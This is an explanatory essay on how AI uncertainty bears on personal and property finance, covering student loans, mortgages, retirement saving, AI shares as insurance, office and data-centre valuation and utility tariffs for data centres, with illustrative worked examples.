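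Early-career mathematicians have already completed most of their training. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. AI is the most likely reason, since OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

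It is easy to read too much into this figure. The question asked only about direction, so a drop from 90% to 85% counted the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, which may have attracted the most worried people, and Brandenberger and colleagues say it wasn't a rigorous scientific exercise. It also recorded intentions, and people often stay in careers they have thought of leaving. One respondent planned to continue for now and be ready to change careers later, which makes sense if the option to leave is valuable. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions, so a later survey might have found more pessimism.

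### Who should bear the risk?

With an ordinary loan, the student bears nearly all the risk. Suppose a graduate borrowed $100,000 at 4% and repays about $7,360 a year for twenty years. If the degree's earnings premium vanishes after five years, the graduate still owes about $82,000. Bankruptcy may not help, because American law makes it hard to cancel student debt that way.

An income-contingent loan ties repayments to earnings, as student loans in England and Australia do. Suppose the borrower repays 18% of any income above $30,000, and the lender cancels any balance left after thirty years. A graduate who earns $70,000 repays $7,200 a year. If AI reduces those earnings to $50,000 after five years, the repayment halves to $3,600, and the lender eventually cancels about $70,000. The graduate has still lost $20,000 a year in income, but doesn't have to keep repaying $7,200 a year from a smaller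 salary.

Private lenders have good reasons to avoid such loans. Students who expect low earnings would be the most eager to take them, and borrowers would have less reason to choose well-paid work. A lender with thousands of borrowers can absorb the loss if one graduate falls ill, but an AI shock could reduce all their incomes in the same year.

Governments can carry that risk more easily because they can require everyone to join the scheme and spread losses over several generations of taxpayers. If AI made the economy richer while lowering graduates' pay, taxes on the gains could cover the unpaid loans. This would work only if the government could tax those gains and voters who never went to college agreed to spend the money this way. Cheap loans with generous cancellation could also encourage colleges to keep selling courses that no longer lead to jobs. Making colleges pay part of the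 loss would discourage this, but they might respond by turning away students from poor families, whose earnings are harder to predict.

Employers seem well placed to pay for training because they know more than students about which skills they will need. But workers can take general skills to a competitor, so employers prefer to teach skills useful mainly to themselves, or to ask trainees to stay for several years. Firms that expect AI to do junior work have even less reason to pay. Employer training therefore probably works best for courses of a year or two, and is unlikely to replace public or family money for a long education such as medicine.

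### What the money leaves out

Many people would study even if it never raised their pay. They may enjoy the subject, want to understand the world, or value the friends and independence that college brings. If someone would pay $50,000 for those things, the earnings premium needs to cover only $100,000 of the cost in the first example. The break-even chance of losing the premium then rises from 8% to about 13% a year.

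AI could change that part of the value too. One mathematician in the survey preferred familiar ways of working to a "maximum AI" version of mathematics, and might leave for that reason. Another felt that AI had devalued papers that had taken countless hours. Students can also use AI to skip the work they would have learned from. Light studied course syllabi, mostly from universities in Texas, and found that by autumn 2025 more than half had rules on AI use, but that instructors had only slightly reduced the weight they gave to essays. A student who lets AI write those essays still pays the full cost of the degree but learns less, and employers may come to trust the degree less.

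## How should a household treat a mortgage and retirement saving?

Soon after their degree, graduates usually take on two more long commitments, a mortgage and a retirement plan. One AI event could affect all three at once, so it helps to draw up a single balance sheet of everything the household owns, including its future pay, and everything it owes.

### One balance sheet

Take the couple with the $400,000 mortgage. Suppose they are both 35, paid $500,000 for the house, have $100,000 of savings in shares and together earn $100,000 a year after tax until they are 65. (All the worked examples here are illustrative.) At a real discount rate of 4%, their future earnings are worth about $1.73 million. The last column shows what they would lose if AI cut their pay by 30%, the price of their house by 20% and share prices by 40%:

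| Item | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Future earnings | $1,729,000 | $519,000 |
| House | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Savings | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Mortgage | −$400,000 | 0 |
| Total | $1,929,000 | $659,000 |

Only 6% of the loss comes from their savings. The pay cut alone costs them more than twice the $200,000 they would have left if they sold everything and repaid the loan.

### Safe pay and exposed pay

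Because the couple's savings are so small next to their earnings, how they should invest them depends mostly on how their pay might change. *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life Cycle Model* (Bodie, Merton and Samuelson, 1992) showed that people who can vary how much they work should take more risk with their savings, because they can make up a loss by working more. If the couple lost $40,000 in a crash and could earn an extra $20,000 a year, they would recover in two years. But if AI had also halved what the extra work paid, they would need four years, and if nobody would hire them for it, they couldn't recover that way at all.

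Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein (2007) modeled workers whose pay follows the stock market over the long run, even if the two barely move together from one year to the next. A young worker's future pay then behaves much like shares, and in plausible versions of the model the young should bet against the stock market. Older workers have less time for the link to take effect, so their future pay is more like a bond. An abrupt AI event could weaken the conclusion about older workers, since it might change pay and profits within a few years.

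A standard formula combines these ideas. If a household wants a fraction a of its total wealth in shares, and a fraction b of its human capital already behaves like shares, it should buy

a × (H + W) − b × H

of them, where H is human capital and W is savings. Leaving the house and mortgage aside, suppose the couple want 30% of their wealth in shares. If their pay is perfectly safe, they should hold $549,000 of shares, so all of their $100,000 should go into them. That is still true if b is 25%. If b is 32%, they should own no shares at all. Few people could estimate b that precisely, which is a good reason to distrust any exact answer from the formula.

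The risk of a rare disaster also favours caution. Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza, in *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, modelled workers who might become disabled or unemployed for a long time. Because these workers don't know how large the loss would be, they take less investment risk early in their careers, even though most never suffer the disaster. *Labor Market Uncertainty and Portfolio Choice Puzzles* attributes the caution of real young investors to similar worries about unemployment and an unknown career path.

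### AI shares as insurance

AI could affect pay and share prices differently. An accountant's pay might fall because AI succeeds, while shares in AI companies rise. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) mentions that AI risk in a person's investments might offset AI risk in their human capital. This offset is also why households in Chen's model pay so much for AI shares.

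This insurance requires a large investment, though. If AI shares tripled when the couple's pay fell by 30%, the couple would need about $260,000 of them to make up the loss. Putting all their savings into AI shares would cover 39% of the loss. Most households could cover even less. *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026) cites Federal Reserve data showing that the wealthiest 10% of American households own about 88% of stocks and mutual funds.

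The shares may also fail to pay out when the worker needs them:

| Future | Accountant's pay | AI engineer's pay | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds and listed companies keep the profits | Falls | Rises | Rise |
| AI succeeds but competition passes the gains to customers | Falls | Could go either way | May fall |
| AI disappoints and investment in it stops | Little change | Falls | Fall |

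AI shares help the accountant in the first future and do nothing in the second. For the engineer, they gain value when the engineer's pay is rising and lose value when it falls. Many engineers hold them anyway. Fortune (2026) points out that a young employee of a big AI company may depend on the same market story for salary, bonus, career and shares. By April 2026, some tech workers had paper gains of twenty times or more. Selling some of those shares whenever the company allows it would reduce the risk of losing their job and their wealth at the same time.

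Shares in any one company can also fall for reasons unrelated to jobs. Carbonaro reports that Nvidia, which designs AI chips, lost 47.5% of its market value between 6 October and 20 November 2026, while the Nasdaq Composite lost 18%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during that time over revelations about his personal relationships, and the shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned. A worker who relied on Nvidia shares as insurance and lost a job in mid-November would have had to sell them at about half the October price.

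Spreading the money helps with this problem. If one of ten AI companies will rise twentyfold and the other nine will fail, an equal stake in all ten doubles in value, while someone who picks a single company has a 90% chance of losing everything. But a fund of AI companies can't protect a worker if the gains go to customers or, as in Chen's model, to private stakes that households can't buy. An ordinary index fund is less exposed to AI than a fund of AI companies, but its exposure has grown because a few technology companies have driven much of the S&P 500's recent rise.

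In a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a more direct form of insurance. A fund would split an asset, such as a global share index, into two claims. Workers would buy the claim that becomes the asset if robots take most jobs by a given date, and investors would buy the one that becomes the asset if they don't. If the workers' claim cost 10 cents per dollar of shares, a worker could buy $100,000 of cover for $10,000 without guessing which companies will win. However, it would be difficult to define "most jobs" so that nobody could dispute it, and an accountant whose job disappeared before most others did might get only the claim's market price at the time.

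### A home as shelter and as an investment

Buying a house pays in advance for decades of shelter. An owner who stays put is protected if rents go up. In San Francisco, Carbonaro reports, the typical asking rent was about 26% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. A fall in house prices barely affects the daily life of an owner who stays, though renting would have been cheaper in hindsight. The price matters much more to owners who have to leave the city, and losing a job is a common reason to leave.

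The land and the building can also change value for different reasons. Suppose the couple's building would cost $300,000 to replace and the land accounts for the other $200,000. If robots halve construction costs, the building is worth $150,000. Buyers may still pay $500,000 for the house if nobody can build more homes nearby, because the land's value rises to $350,000. But if builders can put up cheap houses at the edge of town, the price of the couple's house could fall towards $350,000, which is less than they owe. Owning land doesn't protect them if the jobs leave, as in the shrinking cities that Glaeser and Gyourko studied.

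In a city that depends on one industry, the same event can take away a homeowner's job and lower the price of their house. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of losing the job and a 5% chance that local house prices fall by 20%. If the two are unrelated, they will happen in the same year once in 400 years on average. If a slump in the main industry causes both, they will happen together once in 20 years on average. The unemployed owner may then have to sell to neighbours who have also lost their jobs or fear that they will.

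Seattle and San Francisco show both sides of this. Once (2026), in *This housing market is running out of homes*, reports figures from the property company Redfin for July 2026:

| July 2026, compared with a year earlier | San Francisco | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Median sale price | +6%, to $1.6 million | −4%, to $809,000 |
| Number of sales | +9% | −9% |
| Homes for sale | −18% | +17% |

Amazon, Microsoft and other large employers in Seattle had cut thousands of jobs over the past year, and Redfin counted 65% more home sellers than buyers there. AI may not have replaced those workers, and GeekWire also blames soaring costs. Still, Seattle homeowners faced weaker job prospects and lower home prices at the same time.

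San Francisco homeowners are exposed to a fall in AI companies' value. Redfin's *Bay Area Luxury Home Prices Have Jumped 13% Since Launch of ChatGPT* (2026) found that prices in the Bay Area's luxury ZIP codes rose by 13.4% in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, more than twice the rise in the next price band down. *AI boom heats up Bay Area housing market* (Veiga, 2026) reports that affluent buyers often pay cash or raise a large deposit by selling shares. An AI engineer who owns a house there therefore has a job, savings and a home that could all lose value at the same time. It is too early to tell how the autumn fall in AI shares affected prices, since most of the sales recorded so far were agreed before it or in its first weeks.

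Changes in how people work can quickly change house prices. Mondragon and Wieland (2022), in *Housing Demand and Remote Work*, attribute more than half of the 18.9% rise in real American house prices between 2019 and 2023 to the shift to remote work. This shows that a thirty-year mortgage can easily outlast the working habits that made a house worth its price, though it doesn't suggest that AI will have the same effect on prices as remote work did.

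### A long debt with a way out

A fixed-rate mortgage lets the couple keep paying 6% if interest rates rise. If rates fall, they have the option to take out a new loan and repay the old one, which most American borrowers can do without a penalty.

Suppose market rates change soon after the couple borrow. If rates rise to 8%, their future payments would be worth only about $327,000 to a lender, so the real burden of the $400,000 debt would have fallen by $73,000. If rates fall to 4%, the payments would be worth $502,000, but the couple could refinance the $400,000 and pay about $490 a month less, before fees. Lenders charge for this option in the original rate. A borrower whose rate follows the market isn't protected against a rise, and at 8% the monthly payment would go from about $2,400 to $2,940.

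This protection suits a future in which AI speeds up growth and raises interest rates. It is less reliable if fear of AI leads workers to save more and rates fall, as in Maresca's second model. To refinance at the lower rate, a household will have to show a bank a salary and a house worth more than the new loan, and the people who most need a lower payment may have neither.

The burden also depends on prices and pay, because the payment is fixed in dollars. The couple begin by spending about 29% of their after-tax income on the mortgage. Ten years later, the share could be very different:

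| Over ten years | Mortgage payment as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Prices and pay rise by 5% a year | 18% |
| Prices and pay rise by 2% a year | 24% |
| Prices and pay fall by 2% a year | 35% |
| Prices stay level and pay falls by 30% | 41% |

An AI boom that makes most things cheaper could therefore make a mortgage harder to pay, if wages fall along with prices.

Keeping spare cash may be safer than paying off the loan early. If the couple put a further $30,000 toward the debt at the start, they would finish about five years sooner, but next month's payment would stay the same. In a bank account, the $30,000 would cover a year of payments if one of them lost a job. The bank would probably pay less than the 6% they would save by repaying, so keeping the cash available would cost them the difference.

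### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026, describes a scenario in which many well-paid borrowers lose their incomes. It is written as a memo from June 2028. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI, while the displaced workers spend less, which pushes other companies to cut jobs too. In the scenario, American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

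The trouble then spreads to prime mortgages, which are loans to people with good credit records. These borrowers put down 20% and had steady, documented incomes, so lenders had no reason to refuse them. They keep up their payments by running up credit card debt, borrowing against their homes and withdrawing retirement savings. By June 2028, home values have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, and more borrowers are missing payments in areas with many technology and finance workers. But missed payments nationwide remain well below their 2008 level. The firm describes this as a scenario, not a prediction, and expects some of it never to happen.

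Most of the criticism has been about speed. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes the economist Anil Kashyap, who thinks the scenario has large organisations reacting far more quickly than is plausible. The centre also polled finance experts about the share prices of firms with many office workers. Most were uncertain, and the poll says little about mortgages. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal based on current economic data, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the American labour market (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

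In an article carried by WTOP, Michael Merritt, who handles struggling borrowers at BOK Financial, noted that lenders had learned in 2008 and 2020 how to help people through a difficult period. That would help more with a temporary loss of income than a permanent one. In the same article, Greg Willett, an economist at an insurance technology company, suggested that worried owners might stay where they are, which would leave few homes for sale and support prices.

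On the scenario's own figures, these borrowers could also absorb some loss in the value of their homes. If the couple's house lost 11% of its value, it would be worth $445,000. They could sell, pay 6% in costs, repay the $400,000 and keep about $18,000. After a fall of 20%, they would be about $24,000 short. People who can't make their payments but can still sell for more than they owe rarely need to default, so the danger depends on whether forced sales push prices down much further.

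So far, the data mostly point against the Citrini scenario. Furman's *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) reports that household debt has fallen from about 98% of GDP in 2008 to 66%, and debt payments from 16% of income to 11%. Missed payments have risen, but only from unusually low levels to about normal. Axios' *Mortgage delinquencies are rising in low-income neighborhoods* (2026) reports that, in New York Fed data up to the end of 2025, delinquencies were growing fastest in poorer neighbourhoods, while borrowers in richer areas seemed largely insulated. The Citrini scenario would produce the opposite pattern. Yung's *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies* adds that mortgage performance overall worsened only very slightly.

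But missed mortgage payments, like missed payments on software loans, are a late signal. *Consumers’ Path to Mortgage Delinquency* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, followed Canadian borrowers from 2015 to 2024. Those who missed a mortgage payment had begun using more of their available credit about two years before the first miss, and often missed credit card payments in between. If Americans behave the same way, households that lost income in early 2026 might not fall behind on their mortgages until 2028. Many of the young workers whose jobs have been affected most so far don't own homes, so their troubles would hardly appear in mortgage data.

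The best support for the scenario comes from a simulation in *The Safe-Tail Paradox* (Hurlin and Pérignon, 2026). The paper notes that the borrowers whom banks score as safest tend to have the stable, well-paid jobs that are most exposed to AI. It uses an artificial set of loans resembling the French mortgage market to calculate how much capital banks would need as AI spread. The requirement rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest. The simulation shows where losses could appear if AI reduced the safest borrowers' incomes, but it does not show that real borrowers have defaulted.

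Anderson and Kogler of RiskSpan, which sells mortgage data and models, say the link is hard to measure because lenders' records of borrowers' occupations are too incomplete. They recommend using property locations instead, which would catch a slump in a technology city but miss an accountant who lost a job in a farming town.

The S&P 500 fell by nearly 12% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, close to the memo's timetable. But in the memo Nvidia keeps reporting record revenues while everyone else suffers, whereas the real fall was worst among AI companies. So the match in dates is poor evidence that the rest of the scenario will follow.

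### Three views of retirement saving

In January 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would create so much abundance within a decade or two that people wouldn't need to save for retirement. If that happened, someone who had given up holidays to pay into a pension would have gained nothing by doing so.

Allison Schrager, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in a reply on Advisor Perspectives that people still need to save. Railways and electricity transformed life, but American growth still averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Even if AI brought a much bigger change, people could still need money, because they would live longer and would probably still want care from other humans, whose wages might rise. If AI disappoints, share prices could stay low for years, and the need to save would be obvious. Schrager accepts that extinction would make saving pointless but thinks it is too unlikely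 to plan around.

Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, takes a position in between. He recommends estimating the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement and saving that percentage of what would otherwise be right. For the couple, who will retire in 2056, that chance is about 51% if the Forecasting Research Institute panel's AGI forecasts are used as a stand-in for transformative AI, so they would save about half as much as usual. Denkenberger makes exceptions for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon and for those whose employers match their contributions generously.

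The rule probably cuts saving too far. Suppose the couple would normally save 12% of their income and will live entirely on those savings in retirement. If there is an even chance that money will be worthless by then, the rule gives 6%. But if γ, the earlier measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, is 2, the best rate is about 8.8%, because running short of money in an ordinary retirement would be so painful. If γ is 1, the best rate is about 6.4%. Denkenberger also suspected that the right figure was somewhat higher than the rule gives. A public pension would bring the best rate back down.

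Other people conclude that they should save more than usual. If AI replaces human work, wages could disappear while the owners of capital grow rich, and savings made beforehand might be the only way to share in the gains, as in Maresca's first model.

These views differ mainly in how much they expect an extra dollar to matter. Consider someone who is already saving the right amount for an ordinary future and is thinking of putting away another $1,000. In an ordinary retirement, that grows to $3,000 after inflation, and each of those dollars is worth a third as much to them as a dollar today, so they just break even. Now add two other futures:

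| Future | Chance | $1,000 grows to | Worth of each dollar | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | $3,000 | 0.33 | $500 |
| Money stops mattering | 30% | Any amount | 0 | 0 |
| Wages vanish and shares do well | 20% | $6,000 | 1.33 | $1,600 |

The total is $2,100, so they should save more, even though an ordinary retirement has only a 50% chance. The third future contributes most to the total because, under the table's assumptions, people in it have half as much to live on as they would in an ordinary retirement, so each dollar is worth four times as much to them when γ is 2.

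Suppose instead that the government shares the gains from AI so generously that, in the third future, a dollar is worth only a tenth of what it would be in an ordinary retirement. The total falls to $540, so they should save less. With these chances, the decision changes if people in the third future are more than about 11% poorer than in an ordinary retirement. Someone who agrees with Musk about the technology could therefore still want to save a lot if they doubt the abundance will reach them.

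Employer contributions can matter as much as any of this. If an employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, the ordinary future alone contributes $1,000, which is enough to justify saving even if money is worthless in every other future. Many retirement accounts also charge a penalty for early withdrawals, which matters because someone who loses a job at 45 may need the money then.

### What worried workers expect to do

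In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations about Saving*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found that the share of employed heads of household who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the following year rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% in December 2025. They used questions added to a New York Fed survey of about 1,300 heads of household. People who feared that AI would take their jobs might instead be expected to save more while they still could, which economists call precautionary saving.

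Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than workers who didn't. The comparison adjusts for income, age and other characteristics, including whether people's saving had already been falling. The link was strongest among men and among workers over 45, although some of these groups were small.

This doesn't show that fear of AI makes people careless. Precautionary saving requires some money to spare and some time before the loss. Suppose a worker earns $96,000 a year, spends $84,000 and saves the rest. Fearing a layoff, the worker cuts spending to $80,000 but expects to be out of work for three months of the coming year. Income will then be $72,000, so the worker will draw $8,000 from savings despite being more careful, and would answer the survey the same way a careless worker would.

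High prices also left about 41% of workers in 2025 unable to afford everything they had bought the year before. Of these workers, 35% expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of the others. Accounting for this strain made the link between worrying about AI and expecting to save less somewhat weaker and less certain. Workers who had both the worry and the strain were the most likely to expect to save less.

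The survey also counted planned investments separately from planned savings, so a worried worker who intended to move $5,000 a year from a bank account into shares, perhaps as insurance against AI, could have counted as saving less.

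## How should offices, data centres and power plants be priced?

The price of an office block or a data centre depends on guesses about what tenants and later buyers will pay, because those payments are all the owner gets from it. A homeowner, by contrast, can go on living in a house that loses value.

### How much of an office's value lies beyond year ten

Suppose an office building has 100,000 square feet to let at $50 a square foot a year (the worked examples here are all illustrative). A tenth of the space is vacant, so the rent comes to $4.5 million. Running costs are $1.5 million, which leaves a net income of $3 million. The capitalisation rate, or cap rate, is net income divided by price. If buyers want a cap rate of 6%, the building is worth $50 million.

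Investors often check such a figure with a ten-year forecast. They add the present value of ten years of net income to the present value of the expected sale price. If income grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 8% and the cap rate is still 6% in year ten, the building will sell for $61 million. That sale is worth $28.2 million today, or 56% of the building's value.

AI makes the sale price the hardest part to estimate, because the buyer in year ten will be paying for the rents of the decades after that. A valuer who takes the final cap rate from recent sales is assuming that buyers in 2036 will be as confident about the future as buyers are now. If they want a cap rate of 8% instead, the building is worth $42.9 million today. If AI has also cut income by 30% by then, it is worth $36.6 million, a loss of 27%, even though the first ten years of rent haven't changed.

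Long leases protect less of a building's value than they seem to. The first five years of income account for 25% of the building's value and the first ten years for 44%. A ten-year lease therefore secures less than half of the value, and anyone who buys the building in year ten will have a tenant who is free to leave.

### From office workers to land

Suppose AI lets employers in the city manage with 10% fewer office workers, and they give up 10% of their space. Vacancy in the building rises from 10% to 19%. Landlords compete for the remaining tenants, and rents fall by 15%. The building still needs its roof and lifts maintained, so costs stay at $1.5 million and net income falls by 35%, to $1.94 million. If nervous buyers now want a cap rate of 7%, the building is worth $27.8 million, nearly 45% less than before.

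The rent may take years to fall this far, because tenants have to pay the agreed rent until their leases end. The owner's loan may come due sooner. If the owner borrowed $30 million, 60% of the building's original value, a new lender offering 60% of the new value will lend only $16.7 million. The owner has to find the other $13.3 million or hand over the building.

Land can lose even more. A developer will pay for a site the price the finished building would sell for, minus the cost of construction. If new offices would sell for $60 million and cost $50 million to build, the land is worth $10 million. If the price of the finished offices falls 20%, to $48 million, the land is worth nothing unless some other use pays better.

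Remote work is a precedent whose effect on office values has been measured. *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* (Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) found that it led to large drops in lease revenue, occupancy and market rents. Allowing for changes in both income and discount rates, the paper estimated a 46% fall in the long-run value of New York City's offices. It put the loss for all American office markets at $556.8 billion. Better buildings lost less value because tenants moved to them, while the worst risked never earning back what their owners had spent.

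These are estimates from a valuation model, not sale prices. A 46% loss would wipe out the equity of any owner who had borrowed 60% of the building's value, and the lender would lose money too. Remote workers kept their jobs and used their desks less, whereas AI could eliminate jobs or create companies that need new offices. Gupta and colleagues therefore tell us more about how a fall in demand reduces values than about how much AI will reduce demand.

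Employment is the first link in that chain, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, the BIS found that American sectors more exposed to AI had gained productivity, partly at the expense of job growth. In earnings calls, more companies were also talking about replacing labour. Yet the BIS found that AI had not displaced workers on a large scale. Entry-level employment, which gives some indication of later demand for office space, has fallen in exposed jobs but grown at the firms that invested most in AI.

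AI could also change which offices companies want. A law firm with fewer junior lawyers might take half as much space in a better building near its clients. After remote work spread, companies moved to better offices, which suggests that the best buildings could gain value even if AI reduced total demand.

### Turning offices into flats

An owner may be able to limit the loss by converting the building to housing. Suppose conversion costs $25 million, including the rent lost during the work, and the flats would be worth $45 million. The building is then worth at least $20 million to someone who wants to convert it. It should stay as offices while that use is worth $27.8 million. If its value as offices fell to $12 million, converting it would leave the owner $8 million better off. With a 30% chance of that fall, the option to convert is worth $2.4 million before discounting.

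The $20 million is not a firm floor. If AI also lowered the price of the finished flats by 20%, to $36 million, the building would be worth only $11 million to a converter, because the cost of the work wouldn't fall. Some offices are also so deep that many rooms would have no windows. And the owner can't start the work until the last tenant leaves, so a long lease protects the rent but delays the conversion.

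### Data centres age in parts

A data centre combines assets that wear out or go out of date at very different speeds. The last two columns show how much of each part's cost the owner has still to recover, if each part loses the same amount every year:

| Part | Cost ($ million) | Assumed life | Left after 5 years | Left after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 600 | 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 150 | 15 years | 100 | 0 |
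| Building | 120 | 30 years | 100 | 60 |
| Grid connection | 80 | 40 years | 70 | 50 |
| Land | 50 | No limit | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 320 | 160 |

Market values may be higher or lower than this. Suppose an old chip earns 100 a year and uses electricity that costs 30. If better chips halve the price of computing, the old chip's annual profit falls from 70 to 20. The same progress could make the grid connection more valuable, because more companies would want power. Cooling equipment could gain or lose value, depending on whether it can handle the heat from new chips.

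Now suppose a landlord provides everything except the chips, for $400 million, and borrows $300 million of that at 7%, to repay over 15 years. The tenant signs a 15-year lease at $42 million a year but may leave after five. By then the landlord still owes $231 million. If the tenant leaves and the lender has no claim on the landlord's other assets, the outcome depends on what the site sells for and on whether the tenant owes an exit fee of two years' rent, or $84 million:

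| Sale price ($ million) | No exit fee: landlord keeps | No exit fee: lender loses | With fee: landlord keeps | With fee: lender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 69 | 0 | 153 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 171 | 0 | 87 |

Without the fee, the lender has in effect made a five-year loan and a bet on what a used data centre will be worth in 2031.

In June, the BIS warned about leases of this kind. It reported that outside companies increasingly build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud services) on long contracts with exit clauses. The parties typically disclose little about the terms, and several lenders may hold claims on the same asset. If two lenders each counted on the first $150 million from the site in the example, at least one would not get all of it.

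A separate BIS article, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, describes how a hyperscaler often takes a minority stake in the company that owns the data centre, signs a long lease and sometimes adds guarantees. This keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The guarantees can protect lenders well, but outsiders who can't read them don't know who will bear a loss. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had judged the risks to financial stability moderate, provided that AI companies met high earnings expectations.

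### One tenant's $895 billion

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how much can depend on one tenant. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion.

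These are promises to pay for future capacity, much of which doesn't exist yet. Of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic owed about $69.8 billion within a year of 30 September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. About $214 billion, or 24%, is in contracts that can be terminated or that depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding finance.

The first year's payments are close to Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Payments then average over $100 billion a year until 2030, so revenue has to keep growing. It rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

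Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand was lower than expected. That is reassuring, but he said it before Anthropic signed most of these contracts.

Contract length varies with the asset. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, while some power and site contracts run for 20. Anthropic's stated strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to chips later. This form of staging keeps the company from being stuck with old chips, but it doesn't help a landlord who needs the tenant to stay through several chip generations.

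Landlords can have exit rights too. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

### When other customers pay for the line

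A regulated American utility recovers the cost of its network, plus a return, from its customers over decades. Suppose the network costs $1 billion a year and customers use 10 million megawatt-hours, so they pay $100 per megawatt-hour for the network. A data centre then adds 2 million megawatt-hours of demand and needs new lines that cost $150 million a year. The charge falls to about $96 for everyone. If the data centre closes, the other customers must cover the cost of the new lines, and their charge rises to $115. Timing aside, they gain on average only if the chance of closure is below about 22%.

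E3 (2026), a consultancy, studied household rates in Virginia through the same two channels. New data centres require investment, and they change how the utility divides existing costs among its customers.

The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data centre agreements in central Ohio in March 2023. It had already agreed to connect 4,000 megawatts by 2030, as much as the area's peak demand, and developers had proposed another 30,000, according to News From The States. In July 2025, the state regulator approved a special tariff to protect other customers from the cost of "underused investments".

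The main terms, as described by Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*, the law firm Vorys and Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*, are these:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data centres above 25 megawatts |
| Build-up period | Up to four years, with payments based on 50%, 65%, 80% and then 90% of contracted load |
| Length | At least eight more years after the build-up |
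| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contracted capacity, used or not |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges |
| Security | More collateral from customers without strong credit ratings and ample cash |

The 85% figure applies in full only to the largest sites. Under the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a 50-megawatt customer must pay for at least 36.25 megawatts, or 72.5%. The minimum reaches 85% at about 117 megawatts. A customer that wants to reduce its capacity can also ask the utility to reassign up to a quarter of that capacity to another data centre, which avoids some or all of the exit fee on the reassigned portion.

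The right to leave early for a fee gives customers less freedom than it seems to. Power Magazine reports that they may leave five years after the build-up. For a twelve-year contract with a four-year build-up, that is the end of year nine. The fee then equals the three years of payments that remain, so leaving costs as much as staying. Data Center Frontier describes an exit after eight years, which would save one year's payments.

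After year twelve, other customers are still exposed to the unrecovered cost of a line, which is 70% of the total if the utility recovers it in equal parts over 40 years. In a guide for New Mexico's regulator, Synapse (2026) recommended minimum terms of 15 to 20 years, but half the cost would remain even after 20 years. A line into a growing city will probably have other users, but a line to an isolated campus may not.

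The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta backed a rival proposal that, according to the state's consumer advocate, would have moved more of the cost onto households (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, *Data Centers in Ohio*, 2026). In the example, households would miss out on a saving of $4 per megawatt-hour if the data centre went elsewhere, but would pay an extra $15 if it came and then closed. The tariff therefore looks worthwhile unless it deters many data centres that would have stayed open.

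Ohio's tariff mainly covers lines. In Virginia, some large customers of the utility Dominion will have to pay for at least 85% of the network capacity they contract for and also at least 60% of the generating capacity, according to E&E News' *Virginia to treat data centers differently on the grid*. A lower minimum for generation makes sense if the utility can sell a plant's electricity to someone else.

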